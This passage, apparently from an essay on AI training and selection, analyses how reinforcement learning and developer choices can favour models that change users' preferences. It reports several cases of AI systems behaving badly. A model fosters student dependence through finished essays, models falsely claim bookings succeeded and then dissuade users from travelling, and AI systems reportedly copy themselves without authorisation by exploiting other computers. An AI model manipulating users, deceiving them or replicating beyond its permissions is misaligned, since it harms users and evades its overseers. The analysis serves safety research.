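
A gradient step on fixed data cannot reflect any of these events, because the stored text stays the same whatever the model does to students. The text may still reflect the influence of earlier models. If it contains only conversations that students rated highly, training will favour finished essays as a kind of reply, whichever model first produced them.

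**Reinforcement learning within an episode** can respond to effects that change the reward before the episode ends. An episode is the period over which the algorithm adds up rewards, often a single conversation. Variants do compete here, as different replies from the same weights.

Suppose an explanation is rated 0.8 at first and 0.5 for the rest of the conversation. A finished essay is rated 0.7 at first and 0.9 for the rest, because the student now wants more of the same. If the episode ends after the first reply, training favours the explanation, by 0.8 to 0.7. If it lasts for the whole conversation, training favours the essay, by 1.6 to 1.3. By choosing the longer episode, the developers have made the student's new habit part of what training selects. The renewal and the exam fall outside both episodes.

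Krueger and colleagues note that developers usually want reinforcement learning to change the learner's later inputs, since that is how the learner reaches situations with higher rewards. This becomes a problem when those inputs depend on a person's preferences, because a learner scored on people's feedback can earn a better score by making them easier to satisfy.

**Choice among models by developers and users** can depend on anything that influences the chooser beforehand. A two-month trial could measure whether the student renews, and a school could compare chatbots by exam results. News reports and protests can also influence the choice, although no training algorithm receives them.

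This process is coarse, however, because picking one of eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information. A company that did so every month would supply at most 36 bits a year, which is enough to keep or discard an effect that training has already produced, but not to build an elaborate one. Much also depends on what each round passes on to the next. Krueger and colleagues point out that many outer loops adjust only settings such as the learning rate, whereas population-based training copies the weights themselves and so can select directly for weights that change users.

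Developers can remove much of this limit by using the measure by which they choose between models as a reward in training. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, the ratings helped adjust the model's weights directly, though they could have been used only to compare finished models. A company could do the same with the student's subscription by training a model to predict renewals and using its predictions as a reward.

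### If models keep learning after release

The boundary would move if a model kept learning from its users, but how far would depend on the kind of learning. If the model only updated its predictions to fit recent conversations, its effects on users would feed back into it, but training would not favour those effects, just as in ordinary retraining. If it learned from rewards summed over months, training could select for the student's growing dependence. The behavioral selection model would then have to predict which patterns have influence on a given date, because no single moment would separate training from deployment.

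It would also matter which users shared the same weights. Suppose each user had a separate copy, and the developer started new users on the copies with the best records. A copy that had made its user easy to please would keep that advantage, as a beaver family keeps its pond. Moving copies between users might remove much of the advantage, as context swapping did in Krueger and colleagues' simple tests.

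Models that copied themselves would move the boundary furthest. An earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that developers' current methods fit the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but they concede that this ability did not come from evolution.

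Self-copying alone would not be enough for selection, because selection cannot act on identical copies. The copies would need lasting differences, perhaps from further training or from instructions they had rewritten. Anything that helped one version obtain more computing time, including persuading a person to pay for it, could then meet Dawkins's criterion, even if no developer had chosen the measure of success. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous, though they think intelligent systems might plan their own changes, which would make the process less blind. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

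### Selected effects, goals and harm

Selection could favour beavers that pile material wherever they hear running water, even if no beaver ever wanted or pictured the lake that results. Wilsson's beavers also covered a loudspeaker that played the sound.

The same caution applies when an AI system seems to pursue an effect. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims that a booking had succeeded, their model began to talk users out of travelling. The weights had changed in between, so training could have supplied the new method even if the model had no lasting aim. A better test of whether a model pursues a goal would freeze the weights, block its usual way of winning approval and see whether it found another within the same conversation.

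Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about selfishness. We can say a chess program wants to win, but it has no conception of what it is or how it was trained. They would call an AI system selfish in the ordinary sense only if its own survival were among its unconditional goals. GPT-4o's return met all three of Dawkins's conditions, but we can't tell from that whether GPT-4o had such a goal.

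The boundary is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose that a video site's recommendations cause 100 million people to lose five minutes of sleep a night, and that tired people click just as often as rested ones. The loss would total more than eight million hours a night, but it would not affect the error, the reward or the choice between versions. Someone would have to measure sleep to discover it. If the developers could then prevent the loss without making the recommendations less engaging, training would have no tendency to bring it back. If the same features caused the lost sleep and kept people watching, preventing the loss would require changing those features, just as making a heavy bird's footprints shallower would require a lighter bird.
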